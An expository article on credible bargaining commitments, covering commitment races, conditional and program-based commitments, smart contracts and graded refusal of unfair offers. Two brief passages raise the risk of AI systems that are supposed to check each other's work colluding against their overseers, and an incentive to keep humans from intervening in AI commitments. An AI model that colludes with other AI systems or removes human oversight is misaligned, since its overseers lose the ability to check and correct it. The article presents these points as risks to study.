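# Designing commitments that stay credible without clashing: conditional, graded and revisable forms

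## The clash of commitments and the tests a design must pass

In game theory and the study of bargaining, a commitment is a restriction on one's own later choices that others can believe. A party that can make one often gains, because an opponent who knows it cannot retreat has to retreat instead. But if both parties bind themselves to incompatible demands, such as 60 out of 100 each, bargaining breaks down and each ends up worse off than if it had given way. The advantage also tends to go to whoever commits first, which gives both a reason to hurry. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed designs meant to keep the advantage and avoid the breakdown. These include commitments that depend on what the other side has committed to, refusals that grow firmer as an offer gets less fair, penalties for retreating, waiting periods, expiry dates and fallbacks that both sides agree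 on in advance.

### Why tying one's own hands can pay

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry explains that an agent can do better by visibly giving up an option when other people adjust their behaviour to what they expect of the agent, as they do in bargaining. By contrast, someone choosing a route across a river loses nothing by having an extra bridge, because they can ignore a bad one.

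In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) illustrated this with a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him, since even at $19,000 the buyer would come out ahead. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he really would walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. In a phrase Schelling borrowed from accident law, the buyer has left the seller with the "last clear chance" to prevent a loss to both.

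The game of Chicken has the same structure. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they crash, which is far worse for both than swerving. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other wins, because only the other driver can then prevent the crash. If both do this at once, they crash because neither can swerve.

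### Dividing 100 units

Two parties, A and B, have 100 units to divide. Each either stays flexible or locks in a demand. A flexible party takes what the other's demand leaves, and two flexible parties split the 100 evenly. If both lock in demands that add up to more than 100, both get nothing. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies a model of this kind with a small cost for making a commitment. For now, the table below leaves out that cost and allows only a demand of 60. A's share comes first in each cell.

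| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

A best responder is a party that takes the other's policy as fixed and chooses whatever gives it the most in response. If A has locked in 60, a best responder in B's place stays flexible, because 40 is better than 0. If A is flexible, the best responder locks in 60. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of what everyone will do in which each player's strategy is the best available to that player, given what the others are predicted to do. In each of the table's two simple equilibria, one party locks in and the other gives way.

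If the parties may lock in any number, every pair of demands that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium, such as 60 and 40 or 50 and 50. At each one, a party that asks for more gets nothing. This is the problem of many equilibria. Rationality in the game theorist's sense rules out very little, so something else has to settle which division the parties reach. Myerson, following Schelling, stresses custom, history and shared ideas of justice, which can each draw both parties' attention to the same outcome. A party can also try to settle the division unilaterally by making a commitment.

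A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Moving from a breakdown to either a 60-40 split or an even split is a Pareto improvement, but moving from 60-40 to an even split is not, because A loses 10. So both parties can agree that a breakdown is worth avoiding and still disagree about how to avoid it.

There is also an equilibrium in which both parties use the same strategy, which shows what happens when nothing marks out one of them as the one to give way. Each locks in 60 with probability 1/5. At that rate, locking in yields 60 × 4/5 = 48 on average, and staying flexible yields the same, 50 × 4/5 + 40 × 1/5 = 48. Both lock in, and get nothing, 4% of the time. If the demand is 90 instead of 60, each party locks in with probability 4/5, both get nothing 64% of the time, and each averages 18 units.

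Players in the one-shot game also have no reason to settle on a demand of 60. Compare locking in 60 with a gamble: lock in 100 with probability 0.6, and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible opponent, the gamble yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 on average. Against an opponent who has locked in half or more, locking in 60 yields nothing, and the gamble does no worse while saving part of the cost of committing. By this kind of reasoning, which Pei takes from earlier work by Ellingsen and Miettinen, players in a single round never commit to less than the whole. Repetition can soften this. Pei's main result is that if each division becomes the starting point for the next, players are patient and committing costs little, then in some equilibria both commit to half in almost every round. But much of the worry about clashing commitments concerns one-time encounters with very high stakes.

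### How two demands for 60 come to clash

If B knew that A had already locked in 60, B would take the 40. Parties like these can therefore clash only if a demand binds before the other side finds out about it.

Schelling illustrated the gap with an invented culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When people bargain face to face, the first to attach those words to an offer wins. When they bargain by letter, the oath takes effect when the writer signs, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives, and by then may have signed a letter of their own. DiGiovanni gives a modern version in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a research plan of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each needs time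 to verify what the other has done, both can end up locked in before either has seen the other's move.

An invented example shows how slow news and the rush to commit first combine to cause clashes. Suppose each party locks in a demand for 60 units at a random moment in a 30-day period, news of a lock-in takes 3 days to arrive, and a party who hears in time settles for 40. If they lock in less than 3 days apart, they clash and both get nothing. The chance of that is 1 − (27/30)² = 19%, so each can expect 0.81 × 50 = 40.5 units. If A instead locks in at the very start, A clashes only if B locks in during the first 3 days, a 10% chance, and otherwise gets 60, for an average of 54. B has the same reason to lock in earlier. The chance of a clash rises to 75% if both lock in at random within the first 6 days, and to 100% if both do so within the first 3.

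A party who was sure that the other would commit at the start would do better to hold back and take 40. But each would prefer that the other hold back. Schelling noticed that a party known to be unreachable has an advantage here, because news of the other's commitment cannot deter it from making its own.

### The commitment race

The general form of the argument comes from *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In a commitment race, each party gains by committing before the other, and so commits too early and with too little thought. Kokotajlo's argument is about consequentialists, a term he uses more narrowly than moral philosophers do, for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. If someone has rigged those options by an earlier threat, such an agent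 still picks the best of what remains.

Such agents, in Kokotajlo's words, are both "bullies" and "cowards". They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they will give in to a credible threat. When two of them meet, each therefore gains by going first. In the division of 100, the one whose demand the other has to take as given gets 60 and the other gets 40. Reputation usually limits this behavior. For example, even a consequentialist child will not hand over lunch money if doing so invites a year of bullying. Kokotajlo is concerned with cases where the stakes are so high, or reputation so weak, that this restraint fails.

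Which party commits "first" depends on the order in which the parties learn about each other, each in its own course of thinking, rather than on the calendar. Suppose B examines A's design in January and works out that A will lock in a demand for 60 in March. B is a best responder, so it settles for 40 immediately. B acted two months before A, but B knew of A's commitment when choosing, whereas A will choose without having considered B at all. A therefore counts as first and gets the larger share because it knows less, so being better informed is not always an advantage.

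This is also why the commitments in a race tend to be bad ones. An agent that takes its time over a bargaining problem may discover, or predict, what others have committed to, and if it is a consequentialist it will then adapt to those commitments. It can avoid this by committing before it has thought much. Kokotajlo grants that agents will weigh this advantage against the benefits of thinking first, but he claims that the pressure to hurry makes each commit sooner than would be best for all of them together. In his example, two AIs resolve early on to punish bullying but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, which is a problem of rival fairness standards. They meet years later and find themselves locked into a war.

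One objection is that people rarely behave like this. Kokotajlo replies that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas a software agent might do it by altering its own code, and that reputation may restrain such agents less than it restrains people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that an AI agent's commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can step in, which gives people an incentive to delegate commitments to machines and keep humans from intervening.

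The argument is about idealised agents and no experiment supports it. Kokotajlo himself described the claims as "weakly held", though he later added that they had stood up well. The argument also rests heavily on the premise that the party who learns second gives way. If B would rather take nothing than accept 40, and A knows this, A gains nothing by committing early to a demand for 60. The problem remains, though, because B's refusal is itself a commitment, and B too would like A to know about it before A decides. Still, a designer can change how a party responds to a demand, as well as when it makes one.

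### Five tests

A commitment can fail because nobody believes it, because it rewards greed in others, because it collides with its own kind, because it pays to rush it, or because nobody can inspect it. Hence five tests:

- Belief: the other side believes that the party will do what it has committed to do.
- Exploitation: no opponent gains by demanding more.
- Clash: the design does not end in a breakdown when it meets a copy of itself or a similar design.
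- Timing: a party gets no reward for making the commitment early.
- Checking: the other side can find out whether the commitment exists and what its terms are.

The simplest design is for A to demand 60 whatever B does. Its credibility depends on what A would lose by backing down. Suppose B refuses and leaves A a choice between 40 and a breakdown, which gives A nothing. If A has only announced the demand, A will take the 40, and B can foresee this. The demand binds only if the penalty for backing down exceeds 40. With a penalty of 30, A would still gain 10 by retreating, so B could safely hold out. In the house sale, the buyer stood to gain at most $4,000 by paying more than $16,000, and the $5,000 penalty outweighed that gain. Even a large penalty can fail if the other side can arrange to have it waived. Schelling pointed out that the seller might pay the holder of the bet a modest sum to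 release the buyer, so a penalty is most effective when the other side can't reach the person who collects it.

If the penalty binds, the demand for 60 resists exploitation very well. An opponent who asks for 40 gets 40, and one who asks for 41 gets nothing. A best responder fails this test completely, because an opponent who locks in a demand gets all of it, whether it is 60 or 90. A demand that lapses whenever it meets an incompatible one has a similar weakness, since opponents who expect it to yield have a reason to demand more.

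The plain demand fails the clash test. Two parties who both use it demand 120 between them and get nothing, and a party who uses it against a milder design that demands 45 also gets nothing. The test matters because whatever considerations recommend a design to A are likely to recommend it to B as well. If some of the parties one might meet have locked in 60 and the rest are flexible, locking in 60 beats staying flexible only while fewer than 1/5 of them have locked in, which is the figure from the mixed equilibrium.

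The timing test holds the design fixed and varies only which party learns of the other's commitment before making its own. If B learns of A's demand before committing, A gets 60. If A first learns that B has locked in 60, the best A can do is drop its plan and take 40. Committing early is therefore worth 20 units to A, and A would be willing to commit knowing much less to get them. A design passes if this difference is zero.

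Whether a commitment can be checked is separate from whether people believe it, because people can believe a bluff and can fail to hear of a real commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically answer any nuclear attack and then keeps it secret. The commitment is completely firm, but it deters nobody because its targets don't know about it. A plain demand for 60 is simple because its terms are one number with no conditions. B has to establish that the penalty is real before making a commitment of its own. If the terms were conditional, B would also need to know how A would have acted in cases that never arise.

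## Making a commitment depend on the other side's commitment or reasoning

A plain demand for 60 stays the same whatever B does, which is why two such demands clash. A conditional commitment has terms that depend on what the other party does, what it has committed to, or how it reasons. For example, A might commit to splitting evenly with anyone who has committed to the same, and to demanding everything from anyone else. The designer must choose what the condition refers to, and each choice requires the parties to observe something different about each other.

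| The commitment depends on | What must be observable | Example in the division of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The other's action | The other's demand, in time to respond | "I demand 50 if you demand 50, otherwise 100" |
| The other's announced commitment | Its terms, and that it really binds | "I demand 50 if you are bound to demand no more than 50, otherwise 100" |
| The other's program | All the code that will make the choice | "I demand 50 if I can prove that your code will demand no more than 50, otherwise 100" |
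| The other's similarity to oneself | A trustworthy measure of how alike the two decision procedures are | "I demand 50 if you are enough like me, otherwise 100" |
| The reasoning behind the other's commitment | How the other arrived at it, and what it would have done otherwise | "I accept 40 only if you would have demanded 60 from anyone" |

The conditions become more demanding down the table, except that a measure of similarity reveals much less than the full code.

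Most of the theory concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, each of two players either takes 1 unit for itself (defects) or gives the other player 3 (cooperates). Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff, so two best responders both defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

### Conditioning on the other's action

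Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, define a conditional strategy as a rule that assigns one of a player's own actions to each action the other might take. Because each player's choice then depends on the other's, a pair of rules can fit no outcome or more than one. Their example is two people deciding whether to go on vacation. If the first plans to match the second's choice and the second plans to do the opposite of the first's, no outcome fits both rules. If each plans to match the other, two outcomes fit, because they can both go or both stay home.

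Both problems can arise when two parties divide 100. If each commits to demanding 10 more than the other, no pair of demands satisfies both commitments. If each commits to demanding whatever the other leaves, every split satisfies both, so the commitments don't determine which split to choose. Bastianello and Ismail treat such cases as disagreements and give both players the worst payoff in the game, unless one outcome that satisfies both commitments is at least as good for both players as every other such outcome. They prove that, under this rule, conditional strategies can support any outcome of a two-player game that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one such outcome.

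A party that moves second can observe what the other did and respond. If both parties want to condition on each other at once, they need a mechanism that takes both rules as input and finds actions consistent with them. One candidate is a smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies contracts that hold the parties' deposits and transfer them automatically, which makes a commitment such as "I invest if you invest" enforceable. Such contracts can support efficient outcomes that are not equilibria of the ordinary game.

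### Conditioning on the other's commitment

In 2010 Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet studied commitments that depend on each other. In their commitment game, each player picks a commitment device, and each device selects an action based on which device the other player picked. Let a player's punishment level be the most it can get when the other player is trying to keep its payoff as low as possible. Their commitment folk theorem says, roughly, that any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives every player at least its punishment level. (Game theorists use the name "folk theorem" for several results showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria.)

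To support a chosen outcome, each player picks a device that does that player's part if the other player picked the matching device, and punishes the other player otherwise. This avoids the circularity because each device only has to check which device the other player picked, without predicting what that device will do.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the punishment level is 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies, but so do lopsided outcomes. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. One player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first gets 1.8 on average and the second 3.4. The first accepts this because any other choice triggers permanent defection, which would leave it with at most 1.

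The theorem assumes that the players know each other's circumstances. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend it to private information. In their example, one country offers another a share of a disputed territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, so fighting is worth 70 to it if strong and 10 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that Country 2 is strong. An offer of 70 would always avoid war but leave Country 1 with 30. An offer of 10 satisfies a weak opponent but leads to war with a strong one, which gives Country 1 an average of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74. Country 1 therefore offers 10, and 20% of the time the result is a war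 that leaves it with 10 and Country 2 with 70.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a strong Country 2 would like to prove its strength by letting inspectors assess its army, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could then attack. If Country 2 would lose 15 units in that attack, it does better to keep the inspectors out and fight. A conditional disclosure device solves this by admitting inspectors only if Country 1's device rules out the attack and commits Country 1 to a suitable offer. If Country 1 offers 75 to a strong opponent and 10 to a weak one, it averages 77 and a strong Country 2 gets 75. Nobody does worse than before, and there is no war.

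Under the general theorem, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if each player, given what it privately knows, expects at least as much as it would get under punishment. These outcomes include every efficient one. The theorem depends on verifiable disclosure, meaning that a country can hide its strength but not fake it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also point out that a device in these theorems recognises only the exact device it expects, so it punishes a different one that would have behaved the same way. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) add that commitments about commitments can be infinitely recursive, and that players may be unable or unwilling to reveal their full strategies. In their alternative, each agent proposes an action, sees all the proposals, and then decides whether to commit to the joint plan, which binds only if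 everyone commits. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the division of 100, two proposals to take 60 would bind only if both parties agreed to a plan that gave them nothing. If either declines, both can act as they would have without the mechanism. The mechanism therefore prevents one kind of clash but doesn't settle who gets the larger share.

### Programs that read each other

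A computer program can serve as a commitment device that others can inspect. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to work by McAfee and Howard in the 1980s and to Tennenholtz's 2004 paper on program equilibrium. If both players submit this program, each gets a payoff of 3. A player who submits any other program against it faces defection and gets at most 1.

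This equilibrium is fragile. Oesterheld notes on AXRP that it breaks if one program has an extra space or states the same rule in different words, such as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two designers can use this design if they agree on the exact text in advance, but two who work separately will almost certainly write programs that defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Adding a list of approved programs helps only with programs the designer has thought of.

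#### Proving what the other program will do

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, by a result in logic called Löb's theorem. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Let X be the statement "A's program cooperates with B's" and Y the statement "B's program cooperates with A's". Write □X for "there is a proof of X".

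1. By the design of the two programs, □Y → X and □X → Y. The proof system can establish both by examining the code.
2. It follows that if □X and □Y both hold, then X and Y both hold.
3. A proof of "X and Y" yields a proof of X and a proof of Y, so □(X and Y) implies both □X and □Y.
4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives □(X and Y) → (X and Y).
5. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove □P → P for some statement P, then it can prove P. Taking P to be "X and Y", the system can prove that both programs cooperate.
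6. Each program finds such a proof, so both cooperate.

Step 5 is the surprising one. By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system of this kind can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P outright. If it could prove this for every P, it could prove its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

The blog post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* gives a more intuitive version. A player betrays an opponent if it defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. Suppose a fair player defects only if it can't rule out being betrayed. If it has a proof that its opponent cooperates, it can rule this out, so it cooperates. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone, and two players who know they are both fair can cooperate. Showing that this definition of fairness is equivalent to the original one still requires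 Löb's theorem.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they differ in wording, programming language or proof system, because the argument concerns what programs do. They also don't need unlimited time. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates an earlier result that two copies still cooperate when they search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also built a version of the theory in Lean, a computer proof checker, although some of its results depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

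FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that the other program defects against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

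Barasz and colleagues argue that exploiting unconditional cooperators is desirable because many things in the world behave like them without being agents. Their facetious example is a cold virus that "cooperates" by not making its host sicker, and to which the host owes nothing. Oesterheld is less sure, because an opponent might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that do not exploit unconditional cooperators. A program that exploits the first would then lose the cooperation of the second.

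A more practical obstacle is that someone has to prove things about the other program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this may be difficult or impossible if the program is a large neural network.

#### Running the other program

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. If both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the opponent's action.

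Suppose two copies with ε = 0.05 meet. Each simulation leads to another, with a 5% chance of stopping at each level. When the chain stops, the innermost program cooperates and every program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. The chain has (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 19 for ε = 0.05 and 99 for ε = 0.01. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

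The design is slightly exploitable. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates 5% of the time, so the defector gets 1.15 on average and Oesterheld's program gets 0.95. But the defector could have got 3 by cooperating. A smaller ε reduces the loss to Oesterheld's program but increases the computing time.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines how programs based on simulation can also cooperate with programs based on proof. One proof-based program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". This is easy to prove against Oesterheld's simulation-based program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so both cooperate.

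### Conditioning on similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) replace the full code with a single number that measures how differently the two parties make the decision at hand. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the parties might know they came from the same code base.

In the main example, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so that player defects 20% of the time, which raises its average payoff by 0.2. But the other player now defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first player's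 average payoff by 0.3, for a net loss of 0.1.

With a suitable measure of similarity, commitments that depend on how similar the players' policies are can support any outcome that gives each player at least its punishment level. But when Oesterheld and colleagues started with two random policies and trained each in turn to respond optimally to the other, the policies usually ended up defecting. Policies first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

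Similarity might help parties choose a division, because two similar parties have an obvious reason to split evenly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the measure of similarity, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff, but their result covers only symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets that condition, but the division of 100 doesn't, since a demand for 60 yields 60 against a demand for 40 and nothing against a demand for 50.

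Duclaux and colleagues study partial information more generally, by giving each program probabilities for which program its opponent might be. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, better information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulations where the more successful programs became more common. They treat this as a risk, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might instead cooperate against their overseers.

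### Two programs that clash over 100 units

If the players can only cooperate or defect, mutual cooperation is the one outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma that both prefer to mutual defection, so two designers who have never met can aim for the same outcome. They have to write that target into their programs' tests themselves, because the proof search doesn't identify it. As Oesterheld points out, "cooperate" and "defect" are just labels to FairBot. Two copies of a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, would both defect.

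In the division of 100, each party's punishment level is 0, because the other can always demand everything. Every split, even 99-1, is therefore an equilibrium outcome, as with plain demands, and no split is better for both parties than another. Suppose each program outputs a demand, and A's designer submits the following program.

> **P60:** Look for a proof that the other program will demand 40 or less against this program. If there is one, demand 60. Otherwise demand 100.

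B's designer prefers an even split.

> **P50:** Look for a proof that the other program will demand 50 or less against this program. If there is one, demand 50. Otherwise demand 100.

Each program is part of an equilibrium. Two copies of P50 split the units evenly, by the same argument as for two FairBots. P60 is in equilibrium with P40, a program that demands 40 if it can prove that the other program will demand 60 or less, and otherwise demands 100. If either party in one of these pairs asks for more than its share, the other party's program demands everything, and the party that asked for more gets nothing.

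When P60 meets P50, however, the following happens:

1. P60 looks for a proof that P50 will demand 40 or less. P50 can only demand 50 or 100, so there is no such proof.
2. P60 therefore demands 100.
3. P50 looks for a proof that P60 will demand 50 or less. P60 can only demand 60 or 100, so there is no such proof.
4. P50 therefore demands 100 as well, and both parties get nothing.

The programs clashed even though each had complete and accurate information about the other. Removing the punishments would not prevent this, since demands for 60 and 50 add up to more than 100. P60 would also clash with a copy of itself. P50 would not, but it still fails the clash test because it clashes with a rival that has a different target.

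B's designer could avoid the breakdown by having the program accept 40 when it can't get 50, but others could then exploit it, as they can any demand that gives way. Barasz and colleagues list this among their open problems. They write that in more complicated games, the counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot create a coordination or bargaining problem and give no insight into how to resolve it. Transparency can even do harm because, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, some program equilibria are much worse for some or all players than the equilibria of the original game.

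### When contracts arrive one after another

In a program game both parties submit their programs at the same time. If A could publish P60 first, B's best response would be P40, so each party would again want to go first. Smart contracts create this situation because parties can deploy them at different times and everyone can read them.

In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) model a smart contract as a player removing some of its own future options. The first contract deployed can depend on contracts that other players deploy later. With one contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits and a follower chooses its best response. With two, the leader commits to a response for each strategy the follower might adopt, and can punish the follower for choosing one the leader does not want. In one example, the leader's contract guarantees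 ruin for both players unless the follower picks an option in which the leader gains 1 and the follower loses 1. Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, since a player can always deploy an empty contract.

Suppose each of the 100 units is indivisible and A deploys the first contract. The contract demands 99 units if B's contract limits B to demanding 1, and 100 otherwise. B's best response is to accept 1. If B had gone first, B would have received the 99. Each side therefore has more to gain by rushing than when the only possible demand was 60 and 20 units were at stake.

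In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the order in which players commit makes no difference if they can only cooperate or defect. The leader's best contract offers to cooperate if the follower does, because the follower can always get 1 by defecting and will not accept 0. But if players can cooperate with some probability, the leader can offer to cooperate slightly more than a third of the time in return for full cooperation. The follower then gets just over 1 and the leader almost 3.67. Players therefore have a reason to race to commit first again when the gains from cooperation can be divided in different ways.

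*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) gives an example with several vendors and one buyer. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is profit from controlling which transactions go onto a blockchain and in what order.) If the first vendor deploys a suitable contract, it gets a payoff of 1 and everyone else gets 0. This outcome is not an equilibrium without contracts. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) calls a game resilient only if its equilibrium stays the same regardless of the order of the contracts. This amounts to applying the timing test to a whole game, and the division of 100 fails it.

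Even when code is public, people may be unable to work out its consequences. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that finding the equilibrium of a game with many contracts is computationally intractable in general. They give an efficient method for two contracts when players can see all earlier moves, but conjecture that the problem is already hard with three.

### Conditioning on the reasoning behind a commitment

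A may be unable to tell from B's code why B chose it. Suppose B's program simply demands 60. B may have adopted that demand for everyone it deals with, or it may have demanded 60 because it studied A and concluded that A would give way. The code could be identical in both cases. If A accepts 40 in the first case but refuses in the second, B gains nothing by looking for parties that give way.

To apply this rule, A needs evidence about how B's program was produced, such as design records or training details. A also has to judge what B would have demanded if A's policy had been different, which a later section discusses. The circularity recurs here, because B may have chosen its demand expecting A to investigate its reasons.

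## Refusing unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness

A party doesn't need to investigate the other side's reasons if it responds only to what the other side demands. Suppose A proposes a division of the 100 units and B can accept or refuse, and both get nothing if B refuses. If B will accept any offer, A will keep almost everything. The simplest protection is flat refusal, where B decides that 50 is its fair share, accepts any offer of 50 or more, and refuses anything lower. A then does best by offering 50, so the policy passes the exploitation test.

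Flat refusal is wasteful when A isn't trying to exploit anyone. A fairness standard is a party's rule for what share each side ought to get, and honest parties can have different ones. If A did slightly more of the work that produced the units, A may sincerely think that 55-45 is fair. If A offers 45 and B refuses because B considers 50-50 fair, they lose all 100 units over a disagreement about 5. B could deter greedy opponents with a milder response, as long as it leaves them with less than the 50 they would have got by making a fair offer.

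### Settling for less than either side's fair outcome

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a rule for such disagreements. His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that two programs play for four rounds after reading each other's code. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Four rounds of cooperation therefore give (12, 12), and four rounds of defection give (8, 8). If the second player insists on defecting in one round while the first always cooperates, the totals are (9, 14). Yudkowsky would have the first player refuse this, even though 9 is better than 8, because otherwise opponents who read its code will offer it nothing better.

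Suppose the first player considers (12, 12) fair and the second considers (11, 13) fair. If the first accepts (11, 13), opponents can gain a unit by claiming to share the second player's view. But the first can safely accept (10, 11), because the second player then gets 11 instead of 12 and so gains nothing from its different view of fairness. The second player can also accept (10, 11), because the first gets 10 instead of the 11 that the second considers fair. Both do better than they would with (8, 8).

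Under this rule, a party accepts less than it considers fair for itself only if the other side also gets less than that party considers fair. Each party can prepare a list of acceptable outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair and getting worse for both sides at each step. Yudkowsky's example begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The parties then look for an outcome they can both accept, and fall back on mutual defection if the terms become too lopsided before they find one. Yudkowsky adds that a party shouldn't tailor its list to the opponent in a way that rewards skewed claims about fairness.

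Yudkowsky assumes that each party already has a fairness standard and doesn't say where it comes from. Equal payoffs can't serve as a general standard, because payoffs that represent preferences have no common scale. Doubling all of one player's payoffs changes which split is equal without changing any choice that player would make.

### Accepting unfair offers at random

Players in a repeated game can make an outcome slightly worse for both by defecting more often. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer has no such intermediate outcomes, but the responder can create them by accepting with some probability. Under graded acceptance, the responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability low enough that the proposer expects to gain no more from it than from a fair one.

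Let F be the share that B considers fair for itself, x an offer below F, and p the probability that B accepts it. A keeps 100 − x if B accepts and gets nothing otherwise, so A expects p × (100 − x). A fair offer would have given A 100 − F. The unfair offer therefore doesn't pay if

p × (100 − x) < 100 − F, or equivalently p < (100 − F)/(100 − x).

If F = 50, B accepts an offer of 40 with probability just under 50/60 and an offer of 20 with probability just under 50/80. The table gives the results.

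| Offer to B | Chance that B accepts | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | just under 0.83 | just under 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 20 | just under 0.625 | just under 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 | just under 0.56 | just under 50 | 5.6 | 44.4 |

However much A asks for, its average payoff stays below 50. B gets an average of 33.3 from an offer of 40, whereas it would get nothing by refusing outright. In the honest disagreement over an offer of 45, B would accept with probability just under 0.91, so the two would together lose about 9 units on average instead of all 100.

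B bears almost all the loss from an unfair offer, because A loses only a little when B's acceptance rate is just below the limit. If B accepted 40 with probability exactly 5/6, A would lose nothing by demanding 60, while B would lose 16.7 on average. B therefore needs to accept unfair offers slightly less often than the limit, and it helps if the gap grows as offers get worse. If B accepts 40 with probability 0.82 and 20 with probability 0.60, A averages 49.2 from the first offer and 48 from the second, compared with 50 from an even split.

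The margin must be larger if A might be dealing with someone more compliant. If 1 in 10 responders always accept 40, the others have to accept it with probability below 0.815 to stop A from gaining on average by demanding 60. Yudkowsky likewise writes in the discussion below his post that the penalty has to be steep enough to outweigh the gains from a few exploitable agents.

Other rules can also make fair offers the best choice for A. For example, B could accept an offer of x with probability x/100. A would then get its highest average payoff, 25, by offering 50. But B would refuse even fair offers half the time. With the formula above, B accepts offers as often as it can without rewarding unfair ones.

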